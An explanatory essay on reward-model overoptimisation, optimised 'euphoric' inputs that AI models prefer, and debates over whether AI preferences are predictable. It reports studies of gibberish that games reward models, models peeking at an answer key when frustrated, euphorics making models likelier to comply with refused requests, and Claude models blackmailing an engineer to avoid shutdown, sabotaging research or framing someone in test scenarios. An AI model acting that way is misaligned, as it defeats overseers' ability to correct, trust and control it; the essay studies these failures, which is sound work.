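Reward models, the networks that predict which answers people prefer, matter more here than image classifiers because developers deliberately optimise against them. Part of the problem is that picking the top-scoring answer favours overrated ones, even when every input is ordinary. Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.5 standard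 deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 100 answers scores on average about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. On average, half of that is error, because true value and error vary equally.

This selection effect is also known as the optimiser's curse. Anyone who took the score at face value will be disappointed, but the effect does no harm, since the winner's true value is still about 1.8 and an answer picked at random would average 0. More searching continues to improve the result.

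The result is different if the reward model makes rare, large mistakes. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of a type that it overrates by an extra 20 points. Such answers are only average, but one will get the highest score whenever any turn up.

| Answers to choose from | Average top score, ordinary error only | True value of the winner, ordinary error only | True value of the winner, with rare large mistakes |
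|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

A choice among 100 answers seldom includes an overrated one, while a choice among 1,000 includes one 63 per cent of the time, so a wider search gives a worse result. (With far more answers the value would climb again, because there would be many overrated ones to choose from.)

### When the score rises and quality falls

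Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

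When the optimisation consisted of picking the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would usually write, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for the best of n answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n.) With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes choosing from about 1,400 answers. It would return to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers, because d grows slowly with the number of answers. Reinforcement learning can go much further because it changes the model itself, so each step starts where the last one ended. Its curve has a similar shape, with log d in place of the second d.

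Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to choices among up to 1,000 answers. The formula then correctly predicted the results of choosing among up to 60,000.

They point out that ordinary error can't explain the fall, because the gold score would keep rising if that were the only problem. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained, such as very long ones, which it overrates because length went with quality in its training data. Larger reward models and more training data both helped. A penalty for straying from the original model only had the same effect as stopping early. Retraining the reward model on fresh answers looks more promising. They calculate that splitting the same training into k rounds would add βd × ln k to the final score if the constants stayed the same from round to round.

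Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, so the larger model did not seem to exploit the reward model's mistakes faster. They compared only two sizes, though, and thought neither model capable of manipulating its score deliberately. Their gold model was also a network rather than a person, so the study leaves out any flaw in human judgement, such as a taste for flattery.

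Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 era. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits this kind of training. Correcting for response length did not help and may have made the problem worse.

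Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more human feedback would buy. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people, and recorded the highest gold score that each could support. It grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent:

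√(ln 300,000 / ln 600) ≈ 1.4

Feedback widens the shaping range, but too slowly for developers to count on it to make heavy optimisation safe. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well.

### The answers that reward models score highest

When answers are short, a computer can try every one instead of searching. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten leading reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one, and each model had between about 128,000 and 256,000 to score.

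The highest-scoring single tokens were mostly sensible. One small model gave its top score, 4.6 points, to "LOVE" in capitals, and also ranked the obscure word "sonder" very highly. Another model from the same developer gave its highest score to "freedom". But when Christian and colleagues used gradients to search for slightly longer answers, the first model gave 9.4 points to "LIFE" with the asterisks that mark bold type, about twice its highest score for a single token. A longer search, on a similar question, produced a string that ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.7. Christian and colleagues call such strings linguistic "superstimuli". The label fits fairly well, since the strings recognisably exaggerate features such as warmth, emphasis and a friendly sign-off.

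They also compared the reward models' rankings with the votes of 12,515 visitors to a website that ranks things, people and ideas. Visitors put "Universe" first out of more than 7,000 items, while the models placed it 320th on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The website's users are not a representative sample, but the models' rankings also differed a good deal from one another. Some models ranked words for minority groups close to the bottom, probably because those words often appear in the offensive answers that raters reject, so the words themselves became cues for abuse.

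Developers make a reward model by retraining an existing language model, and the answers it scores highest depend partly on what the network learned before it saw any human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama tend to favour words such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma tend to favour "love" and "friends". The difference persisted when they trained both kinds on identical preferences, and they traced it back to the original language models. Two networks can therefore have different superstimuli even if they were trained on the same preferences.

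These strings are all made of words with pleasant associations. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched beyond readable language and found meaningless answers full of repeated fragments of code and of several languages. They tested these answers on the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well such models judge answers.

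| Answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random gibberish | −3.4 |
| Answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 | 17.5 |
| Optimised gibberish, first search | 33.6 |
| Optimised gibberish, second search | 43.8 |

All 800 answers from the second search scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. Random gibberish scored low, which shows that the reward model does not overrate everything unfamiliar. The high-scoring inputs are rare and took a long search to find. The score sometimes jumped suddenly, whereas a gull's response increases gradually as an egg gets bigger. In the first search, the first seven-eighths of an answer scored about 7 on average, and the last eighth raised the score above 30.

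Ordinary training is less likely to end up there, since it starts from a model that writes fluently and usually penalises it for straying, a penalty that Zhang and colleagues switched off. The milder strings that Christian and colleagues found, which use bold type and a cheerful tone, are a better guide to what a chatbot might drift towards. In that case the language model is like the snack manufacturer, because training shapes it to produce whatever another network scores highly. Its output is therefore little evidence of what it would choose for itself.

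## Language models offered inputs optimised for their own preferences

To find out what a language model would choose for itself, researchers have to optimise an input for that model's preferences and then let it choose. The most direct attempt so far is the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026). In it, Richard Ren and colleagues made what they call euphorics, which are images, text or other inputs optimised so that a given AI model prefers them to almost anything else.

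### Turning choices into a scale

Ren and colleagues inferred each model's preferences from forced choices, using a procedure that the philosopher Iwan Williams describes in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026). They put two conversation transcripts into a model's input, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". The model could answer only A or B. They collected such choices about conversations, images and audio clips from 56 models in total.

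To turn the choices into scores, they assumed that an option's appeal varies from one comparison to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model picks whichever option appeals more at that moment, so the chance that it picks A over B is

Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer then finds the means and standard deviations that best fit all the choices.

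For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversations in which a user shared personal good news scored 2.30, and help with programming scored 0.70. If both standard deviations were 1 (a made-up value), the model would choose the good news with probability Φ(1.13), or about 87 per cent. Conversations in which a user tried to trick the model into breaking its rules scored lowest, at −1.63, below even conversations with a user in crisis, at −1.34. This may be because safety training changed how the model scores attempts to trick it as well as how it answers them.

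The choices were orderly enough to make the scale useful. In twelve models with publicly available weights, a simple readout of internal activity predicted choices with 82.9 per cent accuracy, almost as well as scores fitted to the choices themselves (84.6 per cent). Across 42 models, the models' ratings of their own happiness from 1 to 7 correlated with their choices at 0.47 on average, and more strongly in more capable models. The average correlation is only moderate, as one measure accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in the other.

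### Optimising for preference alone

The researchers used gradient ascent to optimise images for a higher preference score, starting from 256 by 256 pixels of random noise. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so for text they used reinforcement learning, which rewarded strings that a model preferred in hypothetical comparisons. They also made soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into the network in place of words.

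The Center for AI Safety gives an example of a text euphoric for the model Qwen 2.5 72B. It describes warm sunlight, children's laughter, a cup of tea and the "feel of soft grass beneath bare feet". The center's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that models preferred cosy afternoons like this one to curing cancer.

The images were further from anything familiar. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, follows the optimisation of an image for Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a version of the model that accepts pictures. The image's score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image by about step 75 of 500, and settled near 4.5. The exact final score means little, because an option that wins nearly every comparison could score almost anywhere above the rest. But the noise did outscore the best natural image, which makes it a superstimulus in the strict sense, at least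 among the images the researchers tried.

The researchers then had models rank 30 images together with 644 written descriptions. Euphoric images ranked above 97 to 100 per cent of the descriptions, including ones in which cancer is cured and world hunger ends. The lowest-ranked euphoric image came below only about 19 descriptions.

This doesn't show that a model would leave cancer uncured to see a picture, because its choice doesn't affect whether anyone is cured. A person who watched a kitten video and then read an invented sentence about a cancer cure could truthfully say that the video made them happier. A model may likewise be comparing the picture with the sentence, rather than with an actual cure. The Center says that models also chose a euphoric text over saving a human life, but it describes the settings as "contrived".

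Although the researchers had optimised the images only for models' choices, other measures changed too. Models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and the tone of their writing became more positive. In the team's index of realistic conversations, the share that counted as good rose from 79.3 to 96.3 per cent. Scores on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, conversation, following instructions and programming did not fall meaningfully, so the images weren't simply impairing the models. When researchers offered euphoric images as a reward, models also became slightly more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

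Ren and colleagues take the agreement between measures as evidence of a shared underlying property. That is reasonable, but a simpler explanation also fits. If an image looks to the model like a basket of kittens, the model could choose it, report being happy and write cheerfully about it just because those are the usual responses to kittens.

A euphoric image optimised for one model had little or no effect on another, whereas adversarial images often cause errors in several networks. This suggests that euphoric images depend on quirks in one model's weights, though the models may instead value different things, as reward models built on Llama and Gemma do.

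### Choosing the same option again

Ranking an image highly only shows how a model responds to something already in view, so the researchers tested whether models would come back to euphorics. They offered four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, and the others led to appealing ordinary pictures, unappealing ordinary pictures, and images that the model strongly disliked. A model had to try each option once in the first four rounds, then chose freely. Picking at random would lead to a euphoric 25 per cent of the time.

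| Model | Share of choices that went to the euphoric option, over 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |

Nobody told the models which option led where, so they had to use the results of earlier rounds. A language model can do this without any change to its weights, because the earlier part of the conversation stays in its input and provides the record it needs to return to an option.

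The Center for AI Safety calls this "drug-seeking behavior", and Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, writes of "human-like levels of addiction". Both descriptions go too far. The models had to pick one of the four options in every round, the euphoric one carried no greater penalty than the others, and there was nothing else to do. Repeatedly picking the best option under those conditions doesn't show addiction. Rats, by contrast, will cross an electrified grid to stimulate their own brains.

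A test for compulsion would attach a penalty to the euphoric option, such as points lost on a task the model had been given, and increase the penalty until the model stopped choosing that option. It would also let the model decline to choose. Without a penalty or the option to decline, the 82 per cent figure shows a clear preference but not how strong it is.

All three models had to be open-weight, because optimising an image pixel by pixel requires access to the weights. The leading commercial models might behave differently.

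### Wanting the noise or seeing kittens

People see only static in the euphoric images. When asked to describe them, models reported kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, or a blue-skinned Buddha in a garden with deer and a rainbow. This makes it hard to say what the models prefer.

The models may be misperceiving the images. A model could have an ordinary liking for pictures of kittens and babies and mistake the noise for such a picture, as a robin mistakes a tuft of red feathers for a rival. Alternatively, the noise may raise the preference directly. The model, already leaning towards a favourable answer, may then fill in pleasant details such as kittens when it has to describe something unrecognisable.

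If the natural images that the noise beat included kittens, a model can't have preferred the noise only because it mistook it for an ordinary kitten picture. The noise may have won by combining features that few photographs would contain together. One description of it lists cats, pandas, peacocks, hearts and smiley faces. The striped red rod combined features in a similar way.

A fairly simple experiment could help separate the explanations. Researchers would ask a model to describe a euphoric image, have an image generator draw that description, and let the model choose between the original noise image, the drawing and a good photograph. If these scored 4.5, 3.5 and 1.5 respectively, the described content would account for two points of the noise image's three-point lead over the photograph, and something else would account for the remaining point. If the drawing scored as high as the noise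 image, misperception would be enough to explain the preference.

Researchers could also tell the model that the image is actually static tuned to win its approval, then repeat the four-option experiment. If the model's preference is for pictures of kittens, it should switch to the option with real pictures, but if its preference is for this particular input, it has no reason to switch. However, the model might switch only because it inferred that the researchers expected it to. It might also accept the correction and go on seeing kittens, as people still see an optical illusion after measuring the lines. Researchers could avoid both problems by suppressing the internal activity that represents kittens while the model views the static, then checking whether the preference drops.

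The answer affects what to expect from better models. A model with better vision should misperceive static less often, and a more capable one might correct the mistake when someone points it out. Neither improvement would remove a preference for the input itself.

Text euphorics don't raise this problem, because the model can read the words. They do raise the question of why a system without a body would choose a description of grass under bare feet. The most likely reason is that people describe such scenes as happy, and the model learned from their writing. But that leaves open whether the model has acquired the preference or is only giving the answer a happy person would give.

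### Preference, judgement or role-play

Williams examined three studies of pleasure-like and pain-like states in language models, including one by Ren and colleagues. He agrees that all three found internal states that vary systematically with what a model reads, but doubts that they found anything that works as pleasure does in animals.

The states could be preferences without enjoyment, much as some addicts want a drug they no longer like. They could also be judgements of value. A person can believe that gold is valuable without feeling anything about it, and a model might rank conversations in the same way. Or the model could be playing a character. Asking which conversation made it happier presupposes that one of them did, and this may prompt the model to answer as a being with feelings would. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, raised the same doubt when he told Gioino that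 the model might be representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

Williams also questions one of the study's main behavioural results. The researchers gave models a tool for ending a conversation, and models used it more in conversations with low scores, though the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams points out that a model might simply have learned which topics are inappropriate, and that this could lead it both to end the conversation and to describe it afterwards as sad.

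These objections matter less for superstimuli than for AI welfare. Researchers could identify the giant egg as a superstimulus without knowing whether the gull enjoyed sitting on it. For a model to respond to a superstimulus, a preference without pleasure would be enough, and so would a judgement of value that guides choice.

Role-play is a more serious difficulty, because the strength of a model's response might depend on the character it is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied how two models choose between tasks and found that their preferences could change radically with the character they adopted. They also identified a direction in the models' internal activity that tracks preference. Williams reports that pushing activity along this direction could make the smaller model choose a task it would otherwise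 have avoided, but not the larger one. Removing the direction left ordinary choices almost unchanged, so it can only be part of the mechanism. An obvious next step is to make a euphoric for a model's usual assistant character and test whether it still works when the model plays someone else.

The four-option experiment contradicts Williams's claim, in his main text, that Ren and colleagues explored no "more-of-this" action, meaning one that brings a model more of something it responds to positively. The experiment tested such an action, and the models chose more. Williams acknowledges this experiment in an appendix footnote, but argues that the options led to pictures and did not act directly on the model's internal state, so choosing them isn't like taking a drug. He says euphorics are "more like superstimuli".

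That distinction is fair if the question is whether models feel pleasure. People take a painkiller because they feel pain, but they may take another biscuit just because they want it. A superstimulus is like the biscuit, so the four-option result still holds for the question of whether models would seek one.

### Whether models seek out good states

Williams proposes giving a model buttons that change its internal activity directly and seeing which ones it presses again. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran a similar experiment on OLMo-2-32B. They added a pattern associated with pleasant or unpleasant states to the model's internal activity, much as other researchers had done to make a chatbot warmer or colder. The model wrote some replies under this unexplained "adjustment", then received one tool to apply it again and another to clear it.

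The model showed little tendency to seek the pleasant state. After exposure to it at full strength, the model applied it again at the first opportunity in 13.5 per cent of conversations. It used the tool in 10 per cent of conversations with no earlier adjustment, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). The model cleared the strongest unpleasant state on about 35 per cent of turns, compared with 4 to 5 per cent for pleasant states and about 7 per cent for random patterns.

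This looks like evidence that a system can have a pleasure-like state without pursuing it the way rats with electrodes do. But it comes from a single model, and Berg and Kaiser kept the adjustment weak enough for the model to keep writing coherently. Unlike Ren and colleagues' images, the adjustment had not been optimised for preference. A stronger or better-targeted state might have attracted the model more.

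Other experiments suggest that models are more likely to use such tools when things are going badly. Berg and Kaiser cite work by Black and Bloom, who let two Qwen3 models adjust their own internal activity. The models did not ordinarily use the tools during tasks, but sometimes did after a simulated user had repeatedly rejected their work. *The Pain Axis* (2026) offered models a button based on experiments in which animals give themselves painkillers. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) points out that later versions of that paper report that the models' choices do not track relief, so the experiment is weaker support than it first seemed.

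Berg and Kaiser's main experiment bears on how a euphoric might affect a model. They had seven models write about visits to two zones with meaningless names. While the models processed the visits to one zone, the researchers altered their internal activity to add a pleasant or unpleasant state. After the alteration was switched off, five of the seven models favoured that zone if the state had been pleasant and avoided it if the state had been unpleasant, even when the text about the zones was identical in every condition.

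But in the three models Berg and Kaiser tested further, the effect was about as large when the text described visits by someone called Maya. The alteration seems to have made the zone itself look good or bad, rather than acting like a memory of having felt good there. Similarly, a euphoric image may make a model rate it as good without putting the model in a state it would seek again.

The same experiment suggests that the response is learned. Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training. The tendency to choose according to the hidden state was nearly absent in the version that had only learned to predict text. It emerged mainly when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers. The internal pattern for pleasant and unpleasant states was present from the start, and preference training connected it to choice.

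A model would also have to give up something else to search for a euphoric, and a stated preference doesn't guarantee that it would. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did in a virtual environment with costs and rewards. The two generally agreed, but more closely in some models than in others, and changes to the set-up altered the answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour. A model could therefore rank a euphoric above a cure for cancer and still do no extra work to see it again.

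That gap may narrow, because *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) argues that welfare-like states will influence behaviour more as developers train models to have more coherent goals and more stable characters. Ordinary events can already change behaviour. In the paper's experiment on Gemma 3 27B, the model became 38 percentage points more likely to look at an answer key when researchers repeatedly rejected its answers, without altering its internal activity. The paper also notes that states which arise naturally are weaker than those that researchers induce. Frustration that leads a model to cheat is very different from a preference for static, but in both cases an input changes what the model does without anyone giving it a new goal.

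Ren and colleagues' experiment therefore shows models responding to superstimuli and returning to them within a conversation. It doesn't show them searching for superstimuli, because the euphoric was always one of four options and the models had no other task to leave. It also doesn't show them building one, because the researchers decided what to optimise, ran the 500 steps using the model's weights, and presented the finished images to the model.

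## Whether the human taste for superstimuli predicts strange tastes in AI

Few people who read how developers trained Qwen 2.5 VL 72B would have guessed that it would rank a square of static above a cure for cancer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that any AI built by current methods will want things nobody foresaw. They argue this in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* lists why an AI trained to be helpful would want the wrong things as one of the chapter's questions. Their best-known example is ice cream.

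*I Ate Bear Fat to Prove a Point* (Liu, 2025) describes what Yudkowsky thinks aliens would have predicted about human tastes if they had studied human evolution closely, long before anyone made ice cream. They would know that humans need energy from fat and sugar, and perhaps that humans need salt to keep their bodies at the right salinity. So they would expect humans to like something fatty, sweet and salty. Raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream does, so the aliens would have no reason to guess ice cream instead.

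Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to AI. In a passage from the book quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), they say that no simple relationship connects what developers intend with what an AI gets trained to do, which motivations it develops, or how it fulfils them once it has more power. Ice cream mainly illustrates the last of these. People liked fat and sugar long before they could make ice cream, so an observer of early humans would have seen them eating meat and fruit and noticed nothing odd. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly unlike ours. That claim is much stronger than the example supports, because the aliens correctly predicted the general kind of food and missed only the particular dish.

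### How much the aliens could have known

In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky said that nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. But honey, animal fat and salt all existed then, and anyone who had them could have mixed them. Typical vanilla ice cream is about 11 per cent fat and 21 per cent sugar. A mixture of equal parts rendered fat and honey is about 50 per cent fat and 40 per cent sugar, and has roughly three times the calories per gram. If people's liking for food rose with its fat and sugar, they would prefer this mixture to ice cream.

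Both foods also count as hyperpalatable under Fazzino and colleagues' rule for fat and sugar, so that rule distinguishes them no better than the aliens did. If people do prefer ice cream, the reason must be something else, such as its temperature, its texture or how well the stomach tolerates it. Most people could finish a bowl of ice cream, but half a cup of pure fat would probably make many of them feel sick. Aliens who had studied the human gut as well as the diet could have predicted that.

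The book gives two more examples, sucralose (a sweetener) and sex with contraception. Falk Lieder, commenting on the essay *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, argues that all three tastes were predictable. In each case, evolution built a mechanism to detect progress towards something useful, and people found another way to trigger it. Aliens who thought only about nutrients would never expect people to want sucralose, which supplies almost no energy. But if they knew that people detect sugar with receptors on the tongue, they might well expect people to find another molecule that triggers them.

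Lieder already knows how things turned out, and sucralose is as easy to explain in hindsight as gulls' preference for large eggs. A fair test would ask someone who knows the mechanism to name the next superstimulus before anyone finds it. I expect that person would predict the general type well but the specific example badly, which is roughly what has happened with reward models. Anyone who knew that raters like warm, emphatic answers could have guessed that a reward model would score "LOVE" highly, but not which strings of gibberish would beat GPT-5's answers.

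Sometimes it is enough to predict the general type of thing that people or AIs will like. Someone choosing food for a party only needs to know that people like sweet, fatty food. For AI, though, a correct prediction of the type may leave out the part we care about. "This AI likes answers that people approve of" could describe a system that wants to help people, or one that wants text resembling what people approve of, even if no people are left to read it.

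### Six people try the bear fat

The example also assumes that the aliens' snack is worse than ice cream. In November 2025, Alice Liu tested this at Inkhaven, a residency for bloggers. Liu served bear fat with honey and flaky salt on bread and crackers, using rendered fat instead of raw to avoid parasites. About ten people came, and six rated the snack and ice cream out of 10. Liu gave their ratings in the discussion of the online version, *And it was surprisingly good*.

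| Taster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear fat, honey and salt | 10 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Ice cream | 10 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 8.5 |

Ice cream and bear fat received the same average rating. Three tasters preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one rated them equally. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about 2.2 points in either direction. On this scale, 2.2 points is the difference between a good snack and an excellent one.

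Even that range assumes a random sample, but the tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat and then stayed to fill in a survey. Liu also cautions that they compared a snack in front of them with their memory of ice cream, that they may have enjoyed the novelty, and that they may have been comparing fancy honey and salt with ordinary ice cream. Liu rated the bear fat 6 or 7. About an hour later, Liu ate a mass-produced ice cream sandwich and thought it was perhaps worse than the bear fat, but rated handmade ice cream from a local shop well above both.

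Six friendly tasters can show that some people like the aliens' snack at least as much as ice cream, which is enough to cast doubt on the idea that the prediction was ridiculously wrong. They can't show what most people would prefer.

Yudkowsky replied that the snack is not popular in supermarkets. He suspected that some of his followers wanted to prove him wrong or had never much liked ice cream. He asked why nobody was betting on the snack's commercial success if a third of the people who try it prefer it to ice cream.

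One answer is that bears are hard to farm, since they are dangerous and need more expensive food than cattle do. Farmers can also milk a cow for years without killing it. Supermarket sales therefore reflect the cost of supply as well as taste. Beef fat with honey would be a fairer commercial test because beef fat is cheap, and the lack of a popular product like that is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. But maple-glazed bacon is also fatty, sweet and salty, and it sells well. The aliens' prediction is much more accurate if we allow a different animal and some added protein.

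Liu accepts part of Yudkowsky's point, that knowing what people would enjoy is not enough to predict what they will mass-produce, and that with AI it matters what a system would do. But if costs explain why people eat ice cream instead of bear fat, the example works against the argument it is meant to support. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's strange wants to show up as its options widen. People who liked bear fat best and ate ice cream only because cows are easier to keep would move towards the aliens' prediction as they grew richer and more capable.

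A better experiment would give passers-by a spoonful of each without telling them what it was, then let them choose a full portion. More of them would probably choose ice cream.

### Whether people learned to like ice cream

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objected to the ice cream example in 2023 for a different reason. He argued that people like ice cream because eating it has been rewarding during their own lives. Evolution gave them circuits that reward eating sugar and fat, and a learning process that makes them repeat whatever was rewarding. Pope sees the taste for ice cream as a result of ordinary reward learning, so in his view it provides no evidence about how a system behaves when it meets something its training never rewarded.

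He supports this by comparing brains with neural networks. The genome corresponds to a network's training code, since both set up a learning process. The connections between brain cells correspond to the network's weights, since both store what the process has learned. Evolution selected genomes and had little direct influence on what anyone learned, so each child has to acquire most tastes afresh. A modern shopper therefore has roughly the same genome as people who lived on the savannah, but a new brain that learned in a world with supermarkets, rather than one that trained on the savannah and met supermarkets afterward.

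AI developers usually worry about how a single trained network will handle unfamiliar inputs. Pope argues that two systems trained differently will usually differ more than one system does across two situations, so the evolutionary comparison makes AI look less predictable than it is. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, but adds that this isn't easy because they often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

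That is a significant concession, because the equation for reward learning takes the reward as given. In people, detectors that evolved before ice cream existed determine how much reward it delivers. A reward model does the same job for a language model and has the same weakness outside the range of inputs that shaped it. Commenters on Pope's essay pointed out that advising developers to reward only good actions amounts to telling them to use a correct reward function, which they don't know how to build.

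Pope's account also doesn't fit every superstimulus. Newly hatched gull chicks have never got food from a striped red rod, and nobody had rewarded the Qwen models for choosing static. So an animal or a model can respond most strongly to something it has never been rewarded for responding to. The static is weaker evidence than the rod in one respect, because a model is very unlikely to come across such a carefully optimised image by chance.

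Ice cream illustrates the danger of a system that keeps learning from a reward signal that overrates something new, though Pope is right that it is a poor example of fixed learned values going wrong in a new setting. Which danger applies to an AI depends on whether its developers keep training it after release. In either case, developers have a large advantage over the aliens because they can offer a model almost anything and see what it picks.

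### Human concepts and human vices

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, argued in a December 2025 talk that language models differ notably from evolved creatures because they learn from human writing before any training on preferences. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not evolve to want it directly. Instead, they evolved substitute drives such as hunger and lust. A language model already has concepts such as honesty, kindness and harm, and training can attach its motivation to those.

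People understand genetic fitness and still use contraception, because their drives were in place before they acquired the concept. A language model, by contrast, learns its concepts before preference training. Berg and Kaiser's experiments are consistent with this order, since preference training seemed to connect a model's choices to an internal pattern it already had.

But a model that has a concept of what we want could still learn to pursue something else, just as a person who knows all about nutrition can still want a doughnut. If raters reward kindness and flattery together, the model has a concept of each, and the raters' choices may not determine which one it learns to pursue.

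The superstimuli that researchers have found so far give mixed evidence. The cosy afternoons in the text euphorics are a very human pleasure. The static is harder to judge, but if the model really was mistaking it for kittens, then it was drawn to something humans also like and only its perception was strange.

Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AI systems will have alien motives, and he mentions some very odd reasoning that OpenAI's models have produced. He mainly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what such motives imply. A system with strange motives will behave strangely on some unfamiliar inputs, but it won't necessarily do so on the inputs that matter, or by seizing power. An image classifier that labels an altered photograph of a gorilla a school bus has learned an odd concept of school buses, but may still recognise nearly every real one.

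This is a sound objection to treating any oddity as fatal. It is less reassuring if the system chooses its own inputs, because a preference for rare inputs matters more when the system can seek them out.

### Whether the theory can be tested

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a more basic complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares make no clear predictions about present systems and explain every observation afterwards. They say that a chatbot's bad behavior is counted as a sign of alien drives, while its good behavior is dismissed as learned friendliness. By that standard, they say, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The three wrote for Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the debate.

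Barnett and colleagues also go through the evidence in the book's online appendix, which includes models that blackmail people, cheat at programming, flatter users or make antisemitic remarks. They call all of this distinctly human behaviour, and they have a point. A model that blackmails an engineer to avoid shutdown is following a plot that appears in plenty of fiction.

Their alternative, that training on human data produces human drives, is not much easier to refute, because people have done almost everything at some time. An AI's preference for static would count against it, if we could rule out misperception. They also compare training to upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. That is often true, but the same upbringing can produce a taste for pornography or crisps that nobody meant to teach.

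The claim that AI preferences are hard to predict can be tested separately from the book's larger conclusion. Researchers could give forecasters a full description of a model's training, ask them to predict its choices among unfamiliar options, and score the answers. If forecasters did well on ordinary options but no better than chance on extreme ones, they would be in the same position as the book's aliens. If they did well on both, the ice cream argument would be much weaker.

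Even if today's AI systems behave well, people could still disagree about more powerful ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub) thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. These views are consistent, but someone who holds both ought to be able to say what would make them less worried.

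### How far trained values carry

Some of the best evidence on how trained values generalise comes from an attempt to fix a known failure. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

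| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of those reasoned examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, training the model on some 10,000 examples of the right behaviour in scenarios much like the test cut the failure rate by only a third, which suggests that training doesn't always produce the behaviour it targets. The last row suggests that training can still carry over to different situations. In those examples the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet the model behaved far better when it faced a temptation itself.

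The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on a separate automated audit, whereas training on scenarios like the test brought little improvement outside those scenarios. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to match Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

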